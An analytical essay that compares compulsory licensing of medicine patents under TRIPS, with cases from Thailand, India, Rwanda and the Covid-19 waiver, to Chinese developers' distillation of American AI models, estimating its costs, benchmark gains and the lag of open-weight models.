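Governments may choose their own reasons for issuing a licence, but Article 31 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement requires them to consider each case on its merits. The would-be user must normally have asked the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get one within a reasonable time. The licence can't be exclusive, must last no longer than its purpose requires, and must mainly serve the domestic market. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", and a court or other independent authority must be able to review both the licence and the payment.

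A government can also authorise itself or a contractor to use the invention, which lawyers call government use. If the use is public and non-commercial, such as supplying state hospitals, the government can skip the negotiation and just inform the owner. A national emergency also lets a government skip the negotiation, but a licence doesn't require one. American law goes further by letting federal contractors use a patent without warning the owner, who has to discover the use and sue the government for compensation. Medicines Law & Policy's *European Parliament legislative resolution of 13 March 2024* notes that the United States relied on this rule dozens of times during the Covid-19 pandemic.

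The Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed each WTO member's "freedom to determine the grounds upon which" compulsory licences are granted and its right to decide what counts as an emergency. It also recognised that Article 31 did little for countries without drug factories. They couldn't use a licence to make drugs themselves, and foreign factories could export little to them under licence because licensed production had to serve mainly the factory's own market. A 2003 waiver removed that limit for drugs made for countries that can't make their own, and it became a permanent part of TRIPS, as Article 31bis, in 2017.

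Negotiators allowed less compulsory licensing for other technologies than for medicines. Under Article 31, a government may issue a compulsory licence for semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour, and Article 31bis covers only pharmaceuticals. If governments ever wrote a similar rule for AI models, they would probably treat the models more like chips than medicines.

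### How often governments have used it

Three studies have counted compulsory licences for medicines, and their totals differ mainly because they count different things. Beall and Kuhn (2012), in *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration*, searched news archives for episodes in which officials of a WTO member had openly considered a licence. ’t Hoen and colleagues (2018), in *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, counted more broadly. Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, checked and extended that work.

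| Study | Period | What it counts | Total | Licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beall and Kuhn | 1995 to June 2011 | Episodes with documented support from officials, sometimes covering several drugs | 24 | 12 |
| ’t Hoen and colleagues | 2001 to 2016 | Possible or actual licences and government-use orders | 100 | 81 |
| Dunn and colleagues | 2001 to 2024 | Announcements, formal requests (including those from companies and patients' groups) and licences, each for a specific patented product | 149 | 91 |

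Many compulsory licences got no news coverage. Navarro and Vieira (2021), in *Compulsory Licensing*, mention 65 letters, collected earlier by ’t Hoen, in which governments told drug suppliers between 2004 and 2008 that they wanted to buy generics. A health ministry buying HIV drugs in those years could treat a compulsory licence as routine paperwork.

Recent attempts seem to succeed much less often. Between the second count and the third, the total rose by 49 but the number of licences issued rose by only ten. The comparison is rough because Dunn and colleagues also added cases from before 2017 and some recent requests are still pending. A licence counts as issued even if nobody bought the drug. Instances were most frequent between 2003 and 2008 and have since numbered about four a year worldwide. Rich countries accounted for 15% of instances between 2005 and 2014 but 54% in the following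 decade, mostly because of Covid-19 and expensive treatments for cancer and rare diseases.

### Thailand and India

Between November 2006 and 2008, Thailand issued seven government-use licences, for two HIV drugs, a heart drug and four cancer drugs. *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (Baker, 2025) lists the patent owners' objections to the first three. The owners said that Thailand had neither negotiated with them nor declared an emergency, that sales by a state-owned manufacturer were commercial, and that the royalty, 0.5% of the generic's sales, was too low. Thailand replied that government use requires neither negotiation nor an emergency, and that two years of meetings had in any case produced no price cuts. Nobody brought a WTO case, probably because Thailand was right about the law.

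Issuing the licences had other drawbacks for Thailand. Abbott, which owned the HIV drug Kaletra, withdrew its pending applications to register medicines in Thailand and refused to submit new ones. The withdrawn medicines included a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration, which is useful in a hot country. The United States moved Thailand to its Priority Watch List, the more serious of the two lists in the Special 301 review, and cited the licences as a reason.

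The licences still saved the Thai government an estimated $370 million over five years and gave 84,158 more patients access to the drugs. But Thailand has issued no new ones since 2008. Researchers whom Baker cites attribute this partly to fear of reprisals and partly to companies becoming more willing to negotiate.

India's licence for the cancer drug sorafenib shows how the royalty works. Bayer sold the drug for about 280,000 rupees a month. Natco, an Indian generic maker, failed to get a licence from Bayer and applied to the patent office, which granted one in March 2012. The office found that Bayer was supplying only about 2% of the patients who needed the drug, that most people could not afford it, and that Bayer was importing it instead of making it in India. Natco had to charge no more than 8,800 rupees a month, 97% less than Bayer's price, and pay Bayer a 6% royalty, or 528 rupees.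 At that rate, the royalties from about 530 Natco customers would equal what Bayer had charged one patient a month. An appeal board later raised the royalty to 7%, and the Supreme Court left the licence in place in 2014.

Bayer argued that patients could already buy a cheaper version from Cipla, another Indian company, which was selling it without permission. The patent office rejected this argument because Bayer was suing Cipla and might stop those sales at any time. Natco's licence gave patients a supply that Bayer could not cut off.

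### One shipment order in twenty years

Canada passed a law in 2004 to let its generic drug makers use the new export route. The Canadian company Apotex developed a tablet combining three HIV drugs, and the Canadian regulator approved it in 2006. In July 2007 Rwanda told the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs. Apotex then had to ask each patent owner for a voluntary licence before applying for a compulsory one, which named the country and the quantity. Canada issued the compulsory licence that September, and the first tablets reached Rwanda a year later. The order was enough to treat about 21,000 people for one year.

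According to Beall and Kuhn, the tablets still cost more than comparable Indian generics. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* reports that Apotex said it would never use the route again. Dunn and colleagues found five recorded attempts to use it, and only Rwanda's led to a licence. In the most recent, in 2021, Bolivia wanted Covid-19 vaccines from a Canadian manufacturer, but Canada did not add them to the list of products its law covers.

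Igbokwe and Tosato, in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*, think the main problem with compulsory licensing for export is that it offers generic makers no worthwhile business, while activists often blame pressure from rich governments and drug companies. An exporter has to go through a long procedure for each licence, mark its products to prevent diversion and risk being sued, all for an order too small to bring its costs down. The Rwandan case fits this explanation well, since Apotex met no decisive political resistance and still gave up.

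### Covid-19 and Europe's crisis rules

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending four parts of TRIPS, including those on patents and trade secrets, for anything that helped to prevent, contain or treat Covid-19. More than 100 countries supported the proposal, but a smaller group of rich countries opposed it. The decision that ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 was based largely on an EU text (Rutschman, 2022, *Ministerial Decision on the Trips Agreement (WTO)*).

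The World Trade Organization's June 2022 decision on patents covers only COVID-19 vaccines and lasts five years. It lets developing countries license vaccine patents without negotiating first and export any amount of the output to one another. Rutschman points out that only the export rule is new, because the rest mostly clarifies what Article 31 already allowed. The decision also leaves out trade secrets, although a manufacturer licensed to use the patents on an mRNA vaccine would still need a great deal of unpublished know-how to make it. The shortage of doses had largely passed by the time of the decision, and no country is known to have used it.

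A footnote encourages developing countries that can already make the vaccines to promise not to use the decision, and China had said a month earlier that it would not. China lost little by promising this, because it had its own vaccines, but the promise is still a rare example of China publicly giving up a right to override foreign patents.

The European Union has since adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission issue a single licence for all member states. Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations* gives the regulation's starting date as 19 January 2026. The Commission can act only after the EU has formally declared a crisis, and only if voluntary agreements could not secure the product in time. The licence ends with the crisis, the owner must receive adequate payment, and nobody may export products made under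 it. Medicines Law & Policy criticised a 2024 draft for treating licences as a last resort, which TRIPS does not require.

The regulation excludes defence products, and a press statement reposted by Press Club Brussels said that the deal behind it also left out gas and chips. The regulation does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. According to Medicines Law & Policy, the Commission's original proposal would have secured access to know-how as well as patents. Governments therefore chose not to compel disclosure of trade secrets even though they had just been through a vaccine shortage.

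### What happens to invention

Drug companies object that compulsory licences discourage research. CSIS's *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals* argues that even when owners receive royalties, the possibility of a licence makes the return on risky research less certain. The best evidence on this question comes from the First World War, when the United States confiscated German-owned patents. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed thousands of chemical patents to American companies.

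In a 2012 paper, the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena sorted nearly 130,000 American chemical patents into narrow technical fields. They compared fields in which American companies had received licences to German patents with similar fields in which they had not. After the war, American inventors patented about 20% more in the licensed fields than the comparison predicted. The increase took most of a decade to appear in full, which suggests that companies first had to learn how to use the inventions. The American company that had bought Bayer's local business struggled to make some of the drugs, and in 1923 it agreed to share profits with Bayer in return for technical help.

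In 2017 Moser, Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi found that invention in Germany rose by about 28% in the licensed fields. Losing the patents evidently did not stop German companies from inventing, perhaps because they now faced American competitors. But this was a single wartime seizure, so German companies had no reason to expect the United States to take their next patents too, whereas an AI laboratory has good reason to expect rivals to distil its next model.

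The American result suggests that copying can teach companies to invent. That is encouraging for Chinese developers, and it is one reason American officials worry about distillation. The result is weaker evidence that stopping distillation now would make much difference, because Chinese laboratories already employ many capable researchers and publish their own new methods.

### A licence to use something unpublished

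A compulsory licence worked for sorafenib because Bayer's patent had disclosed the molecule. Natco could make the drug and lacked only permission. A developer distilling a closed AI model needs access to the model, not a patent licence, and a patent office cannot grant that access. If the Chinese government licensed every Chinese patent that OpenAI or Anthropic holds, Chinese developers would still not receive the models' weights or training data.

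A compulsory licence is more useful when a model's weights are already public. Meta's licences for some recent Llama models that can interpret images withhold rights from companies based in the EU, although anybody can download the files. A licence from the Commission would let European companies use those models immediately. But it would have to override copyright and contract terms, and the new EU regulation covers only patents and closely related rights. Compulsory licensing would be least useful for closed models, the ones distillers most want to copy, because their weights are not public.

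### Ordering a company to share its secrets

To compel access to a closed model, a government would have to order the developer to hand over trade secrets. Hardly any patent law provides for this. Of the 15 middle-income countries Baker examined, only Turkey requires patent owners to share all the information a licensee needs. The 2025 pandemic treaty refers to technology transfer on "mutually agreed" terms, though it leaves states' existing powers intact.

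Some lawyers argue that TRIPS allows such orders. Article 39 protects secrets only against dishonest conduct, and a licensee that receives a secret under a government order, pays for it and keeps it confidential has arguably done nothing dishonest. The argument seems reasonable, but no WTO panel has tested it.

An AI laboratory's most valuable secret is its model weights, and forcing it to disclose them would be far riskier than licensing a drug. A drug manufacturer has to stop production when its licence expires, but a government could not be sure that every copy of the weights was gone when a licence to use them expired. A single leak would make the model available to everyone. A government could also compel disclosure only from companies within its reach, so Washington could make Anthropic hand over Claude's weights but Beijing could not.

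A government might instead order a laboratory to provide a service, without requiring it to hand over the model weights. The US Defense Department reportedly threatened this in February 2026. It wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's safety limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and officials raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production. Anthropic refused, and in response the government told federal agencies to stop using its products. This is probably the closest any government has come to a compulsory licence for a leading closed model.

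Other proposals for compulsory access concern data more than models. In September 2025 an American judge, who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, ordered the company to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. Google's chief executive had testified that a broader version of the order would let rivals reverse engineer its technology. Courts could use the same remedy against an AI laboratory with an illegal monopoly, and Article 31 relaxes its conditions for licences that correct anti-competitive behaviour. But several laboratories now compete closely, so it would be hard to show that any has a monopoly.

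In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed in a working paper that authors and publishers be required to license their work for AI training in return for royalties. An AI laboratory that welcomed this would find it awkward to oppose compulsory licensing of its own models' answers on the same terms.

### Threatening a licence

Governments have often won concessions by threatening to issue a compulsory licence. Brazil got discounts on HIV drugs this way several times before it issued a licence in 2007. The United States, which had complained about Brazil's policy, got a discount on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin after publicly considering a licence during the anthrax attacks of 2001. Of the 24 episodes Beall and Kuhn studied, only one, in India, ended with no licence, discount or voluntary agreement. This count overstates how well threats work, because the study left out requests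 that officials did not support.

Actual licences can also bring concessions. Malaysia licensed the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 2017, and its maker, Gilead, added the country to a voluntary licence that had excluded it. Malaysia then bought generics for $33–35 per 28 days of treatment, compared with an original price of $11,200. When Israel licensed the HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir in March 2020, hoping it would work against Covid-19, AbbVie stopped enforcing its patents on the drug worldwide. Abbott had defended the same drug, Kaletra, against Thailand before AbbVie split off from it.

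CSIS is more sceptical, saying that Brazil's threats won only short-term price cuts and did not build up local manufacturing. It adds that no country that threatened to license the flu drug Tamiflu in 2005 managed to produce any, and that supply improved only when Roche, the patent owner, licensed manufacturers in China and India. But Roche granted those voluntary licences after several governments had threatened it, and Beall and Kuhn count two of them as outcomes of the threats. Beall and Kuhn's reading is more convincing, though they don't show that Roche would have refused without the pressure.

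A threat of compulsory licensing works when the government could plausibly carry it out and the company has sales to lose. Brazil and Thailand both had state drug factories, and the drug companies wanted to keep selling there. These conditions give the Chinese government little leverage over American AI laboratories. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and Chinese developers are already doing what a licence would allow, so the government can only offer to make them stop.

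India, Brazil or the EU would be better placed to threaten a licence, because American laboratories have many customers there. But they would not need to, since their companies can already switch to a Chinese open-weight model. This competition may already have had some effect. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August it released its first open-weight language models since 2019. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but drug companies have cut prices under less pressure.

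### Tolerated distillation as a licence

A Chinese developer that trains on an American model's answers, and expects no trouble from Chinese courts or regulators, is in some ways like Natco after March 2012, because it can copy a foreign company's product without that company's consent. But if Beijing's inaction is a kind of licence, it comes with almost none of the conditions that Article 31 imposes.

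| Condition in Article 31 | India's sorafenib licence | Distillation that a state tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Officials consider each case | The patent office heard both companies | Nobody decides anything |
| The user first asks the owner | Natco asked Bayer | The laboratory's terms have already refused |
| Limited scope and duration | One drug, in India, until the patent expired | No limits |
| Mainly for the domestic market | Sales in India only | Open weights reach every country at once |
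| Adequate payment | 6% of sales, later 7% | At most the ordinary price of the answers |
| Independent review | An appeal board and the courts | None |

A compulsory licence is an exception to an exclusive right that the state has granted. China has granted AI laboratories no such right over their models' answers, so calling its position a compulsory licence assumes that the laboratories already have the right they are asking for. The United States has probably not granted one either. India before 2005 is a closer match to China, because it had no drug product patents and so owed nobody a royalty. Compulsory licensing is more useful for working out what a state could add if it wanted to regulate distillation without banning it.

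A royalty would be the most obvious addition, but it would be difficult to set. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, a 6% royalty would be 90 cents per million tokens. The active ingredient in Natco's tablet was entirely Bayer's invention, but outsiders can't measure how much of K3's ability came from Claude, so any fixed rate would be a guess. The 90 cents also wouldn't make up for losing a customer who would otherwise have paid the laboratory's full price.

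The limits a licence could set would matter more, especially to a government worried about weapons. A licence could allow a developer to train on another model's answers only if it left out dangerous subjects, tested the distilled model's safeguards and delayed publishing the weights. To impose these conditions, Beijing would have to admit that Chinese companies distil American models, require those companies to register, and inspect their training data. The companies would have little reason to cooperate, since their distillation is now tolerated without any of these requirements. The conditions would also stop working once a developer published the weights, because people who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards.

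India's patent office refused to count Cipla's cheaper sorafenib partly because Bayer could still stop Cipla from selling it. Generic makers and health ministries want formal licences because a patent holder can end copying that it has tolerated. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, so a formal licence would give Chinese developers and their customers little that they do not already have.

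An international agreement against distillation would create a right, to which exceptions could then be made. After signing TRIPS, poorer countries used Article 31 to allow the use of patented drugs without the owner's consent. Under a treaty that banned distillation with no exceptions, China would have to accept a stricter rule for AI models than it accepts for cancer drugs. Negotiators could offer a version of government use, under which a state could query and distil any model for safety testing or public research without the owner's consent, provided that it paid for the answers and did not publish the weights. American laboratories would dislike this, as drug companies disliked Article 31.

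## How much a copy reproduces

Whether China bans, licenses or keeps tolerating distillation matters only to the extent that a student model acquires its teacher's abilities. Medicines offer a rough scale for how fully something can be copied, because some are easy to copy almost exactly and others are hard to copy even with the information in their patents.

### Three ways to copy a medicine

The active ingredient of most tablets is a small molecule, which a chemist can reproduce exactly, so the generic maker only has to show bioequivalence. Researchers measure the drug's peak concentration in volunteers' blood and the total exposure over time. Regulators generally accept the copy if the ratio of generic to original, including its margin of error, falls between 80% and 125% on both measures. Copies usually come much closer than that. A 2009 review of 2,070 such studies by staff at the FDA,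 the American medicines regulator, found an average difference in total exposure of less than 4%.

A biosimilar is a near-copy of a drug made by living cells, usually a large protein such as an antibody. Two cell lines never make exactly the same mixture, and the originator keeps its cells and much of its process secret. Dozens of patents may cover one such drug. *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) explains that each patent can describe its invention properly while none explains how to combine the inventions into a finished product. The biosimilar company therefore buys many packs of the original, measures how much they vary, and adjusts its own cells and process until its protein falls within the same range. Regulators have usually wanted a comparative trial in patients as well. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping that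 trial for many products, saying that it takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average.

Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, had even less to work with. In June 2021 the World Health Organization chose it to learn how to make mRNA vaccines and then teach manufacturers in other countries. Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but neither it nor Pfizer would help. Afrigen and scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine and scientific papers to make a laboratory version by early February 2022. Making it reliably, to the standard required for injecting people, took much longer. Afrigen had hoped to start human trials by the end of 2022 but had not done so a year later.

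The figures below for generics and biosimilars are estimates the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2009. The figure for Afrigen is the approximate budget of the whole programme, including training other manufacturers.

| Copy | What the copier has | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic tablet | The molecule and samples of the product | $1–5 million | 3–5 years |
| Biosimilar | Samples and patents, but not the cells or the full process | $100–200 million | 8–10 years |
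| Afrigen's vaccine | A published sequence and scientific papers | Roughly $100 million over five years | Seven months to a laboratory version, with no human trial after two and a half years |

### What a student gains from a teacher

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and several smaller models distilled from it. The distillation was authorised, so DeepSeek had the full reasoning traces and no reason to hide the results. At about the same time Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, ran a much smaller experiment called *s1*. They chose 1,000 hard questions, collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning traces for them, and trained a student model on the questions and traces in 26 minutes on 16 chips.

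Both groups used 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and reported scores on the same three tests. AIME is a 30-question American school mathematics competition, and MATH is a larger set of competition problems. GPQA consists of postgraduate science questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B as Alibaba released it | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
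| After 1,000 Gemini traces | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| After reinforcement learning alone, by DeepSeek | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| After about 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The comparison is imperfect because the two groups tested separately, the Stanford group started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and part of that group's AIME gain came from forcing the model to reason for longer. But the pattern is clear enough. The original Qwen model scored 53 points below R1 on AIME. Training on a thousand traces closed 30 points of that gap, and training on 800 times as many examples closed 46. On GPQA the gap was 22.5 points, and even the larger dataset closed only 13. A student seems to quickly learn the way of working that competition mathematics rewards, but science questions also need knowledge,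 which a model gets mostly from its first stage of training.

The size of the student matters too. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token it produces, according to Epoch AI, so the 32-billion-parameter student was nearly as large by that measure. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA, the latter not much better than guessing. It still scored 83.9% on MATH, so judging a copy by one test can be misleading.

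Several experiments suggest that a student model gains much of its ability from the larger model's reasoning traces. Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported in 2023 that a student with 770 million parameters could beat a 540-billion-parameter model on a test of logical inference, using only 80% of the available examples, if it learned from the larger model's explanations as well as from labelled answers. Without the explanations, the same student fell short even when trained on every example.

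In 2025, Dacheng Li and colleagues at Berkeley trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 long reasoning traces, which raised its AIME score from about 17% to 57%. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered the model's score by only about 3 points, but shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more. The model was evidently learning how to set out and check an argument, and it mattered much less whether a particular argument reached the right number.

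### Where reinforcement learning takes over

In DeepSeek's experiment, distillation beat reinforcement learning alone by 25 points on AIME. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the opposite when they trained models from several families on the same questions by one method or the other. Reinforcement learning gave the higher average score across three sets of mathematics problems in almost every case. The most likely reason the results differ is the teacher. DeepSeek's students learned from R1, while most of those in the 2026 study learned from a weaker model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

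The Oxford result most relevant to Chinese developers is that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. The researchers tested this only on models with up to 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones.

The combination works because reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model produces. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. In 64 attempts it will almost certainly never succeed, so training has nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises its success rate to one in twenty, 64 attempts will include at least one success about 96% of the time. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation improved a model's first-attempt accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, but did more to improve its chance of succeeding within many attempts. This gave the later training more correct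 answers to reinforce.

A teacher is therefore most useful at the beginning, or when a developer moves into a subject where its own model is very weak. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives the example of a research-level physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A developer could collect some prompts and use a leading model's answers to them as a first training set. Lambert says a great deal of work follows, including generating and filtering more examples and long reinforcement learning, and thinks distillation contributes less as that later work grows. The most capable model is often not the best teacher. Developers of fully open models have struggled to get good results from the strongest models, and have sometimes done better with a smaller one.

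Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The saving appeared to be more than a hundredfold on the MATH benchmark but only severalfold on GPQA, and student models trained heavily for particular benchmarks tend to do worse on other tasks. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI guessed that distillation lets a developer use several times less computing power for the same performance. That would considerably narrow, but not close, the roughly tenfold gap between the leading American companies and their poorer competitors.

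### The price of 16 million answers

Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with Claude gives some idea of what a distiller pays. Suppose that each answer was 2,000 tokens long and that the distillers paid $15 per million output tokens, then the list price of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million × $15 = $480,000

The length of each exchange is the weakest assumption. Lambert, in Interconnects, supposed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the cost between $2.4 million and $6 million. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, which would cost $60,000 at the same price.

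The $480,000 is about 9% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of its V3 model, and less than half a percent of the more than $100 million that Sam Altman has said GPT-4 cost. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold. If, for example, the answers let a $5.6 million run do the work of one costing four times as much, the developer would save more than $16 million by spending $480,000.

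American agencies have called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. DeepSeek's own report says the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments. But buying the data can't have added much. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which would cost $4,500 at 2,000 tokens each and about $56,000 at 25,000. DeepSeek may have used many more that Anthropic didn't find, and it probably questioned other companies' models. Even so, the large omission is the money American laboratories spent on making the teacher models, which distillers don't pay for.

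The estimate of $480,000 also leaves out some of the distiller's own costs. Suitable prompts are expensive to produce at scale, according to Libon and colleagues. Lambert estimates that a typical early training set has around a million prompts and says that getting them is often the hardest part. A coding agent resends files and earlier messages at every step, so the distiller pays for a lot of input as well as output. The distiller also pays for some answers that turn out to be useless and for the computing power to train the student. But the distiller may pay less than the list price. Resellers offer access to American models at a fraction of it, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and companies have shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

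A developer that wants to match a leading model across the board is in much the same position as a company making a biosimilar. Buying packs of the original drug is a small part of the biosimilar company's costs, and most of the money goes on building a process that can produce something like it. The developer likewise needs its own large base model, chips and reinforcement learning. It does have some advantages. It can ask the leading model for samples designed to teach it what it wants to know, and a reasoning trace shows something of how that model worked, whereas a vial of antibody doesn't show how it was made.

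A developer that wants only one skill can spend much less. The Stanford group started from Alibaba's free open-weight model and made it far better at mathematics while spending almost nothing on computing. The result is closer to a generic tablet, although most of the ability was already in Alibaba's model.

Some AI developers, like Afrigen, work from published information without using the originator's outputs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. These developers didn't face the obstacle that held Afrigen up, because a model that works on the developer's own computers needs no separate factory. A ban on distillation would not prevent this kind of copying.

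### What the Chinese documents show

A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne on 17 November, drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It found that distillation has moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies have built software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training material.

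Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 of o1's answers into 10,750 training examples, but warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

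GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then. Using it to train a small model is a sensible way to make a cheap product, but not how a company would catch up with the best American models. Much of what Reuters found seems to be of this kind. It also fits what Beijing has been encouraging, as in the policy on AI in manufacturing that eight government agencies published in January, which supports distillation, though Chinese government documents contain no instruction to distil American models in particular.

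The documents are weaker evidence about the leading developers. A company that breaks Anthropic's terms to train its next flagship model has good reason not to say so in a paper or a job advertisement. The review shows that distillation is common in China, but it can't show how much of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's latest model came from it.

### How far behind the open models are

The time Chinese developers take to match a leading American model is one measure of the combined effect of everything they do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No open model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag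 had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags.

- In May, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models since January at four months on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it had found about three months.
- Chinese models of every kind, open and closed, trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023, and by between four and 14 months at different times, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis.
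- On cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a specialised version of the Epoch index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put the lag at four to seven months in August.
- On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

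Open models also look worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts them eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Lambert has also said that the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks makes them appear less far behind than they are. Raschka's 64 days is therefore probably at the short end, and four to eight months is a better guess for most purposes. None of these measures include models that laboratories have not released.

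A lag of a few months is short compared with medicine, where a biosimilar takes most of a decade, and a model that far behind can still have some dangerous abilities. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

The lag can't show how much came from distillation, but a short lag limits how much could have come from the model that was matched. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run might take about three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared two months after Fable 5.1, the model it matched, so on that assumption Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5.1 was available to copy. Kimi could have learned from earlier versions of Claude, but then either its own training took it past them or they were already nearly as good.

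### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim for distillation's importance, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy in their joint advisory of September 2026. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

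The scale and sophistication of the companies' campaigns are not reliable evidence of dependence, though the advisory treats them as such. The companies took billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion, mostly ordinary text. Small volumes can also matter, since a thousand well-chosen traces greatly improved the Stanford student model. The companies' sophisticated efforts to avoid detection perhaps show only that they wanted the answers badly.

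Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with model release dates. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of release dates. Later versions of V3, such as V3.2, released that December, could have learned from all three, but the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, came out too early. The agencies may have better evidence than they published, but the dates need correcting before anyone relies on this list.

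They also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train a leading model. This is a good reply to the idea that K3 owes its general ability to Fable, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on a small set of answers within days. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it may help later models.

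Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the fullest case that the effect of distillation is overstated. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' outputs, and so has both an interest in the question and first-hand knowledge of the work. Beren argues that American laboratories do a kind of distillation from people, by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' written solutions. Chinese laboratories use American models instead because it is much cheaper and nearly as good, and they could hire Chinese experts if they lost access. Beren also argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which a laboratory must do with its own model's attempts. DeepSeek's first R1 paper included a version that learned to reason this way without starting from a teacher model's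 examples. It worked, though it was less efficient and its writing was odd.

Beren is probably right that cutting off access would not stop Chinese progress. But a "vastly cheaper" method is a serious advantage for companies with a tenth of their rivals' computing power, and hiring experts takes time. The student experiments also suggest that distillation gives a developer a quick, inexpensive start on a new ability, and that how far it gets depends on later reinforcement learning. So distillation is a useful shortcut for the Chinese companies, but less than the "core" the agencies describe. The gap may not have narrowed much, which further weakens the American official's argument. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, as saying the gap may be widening.

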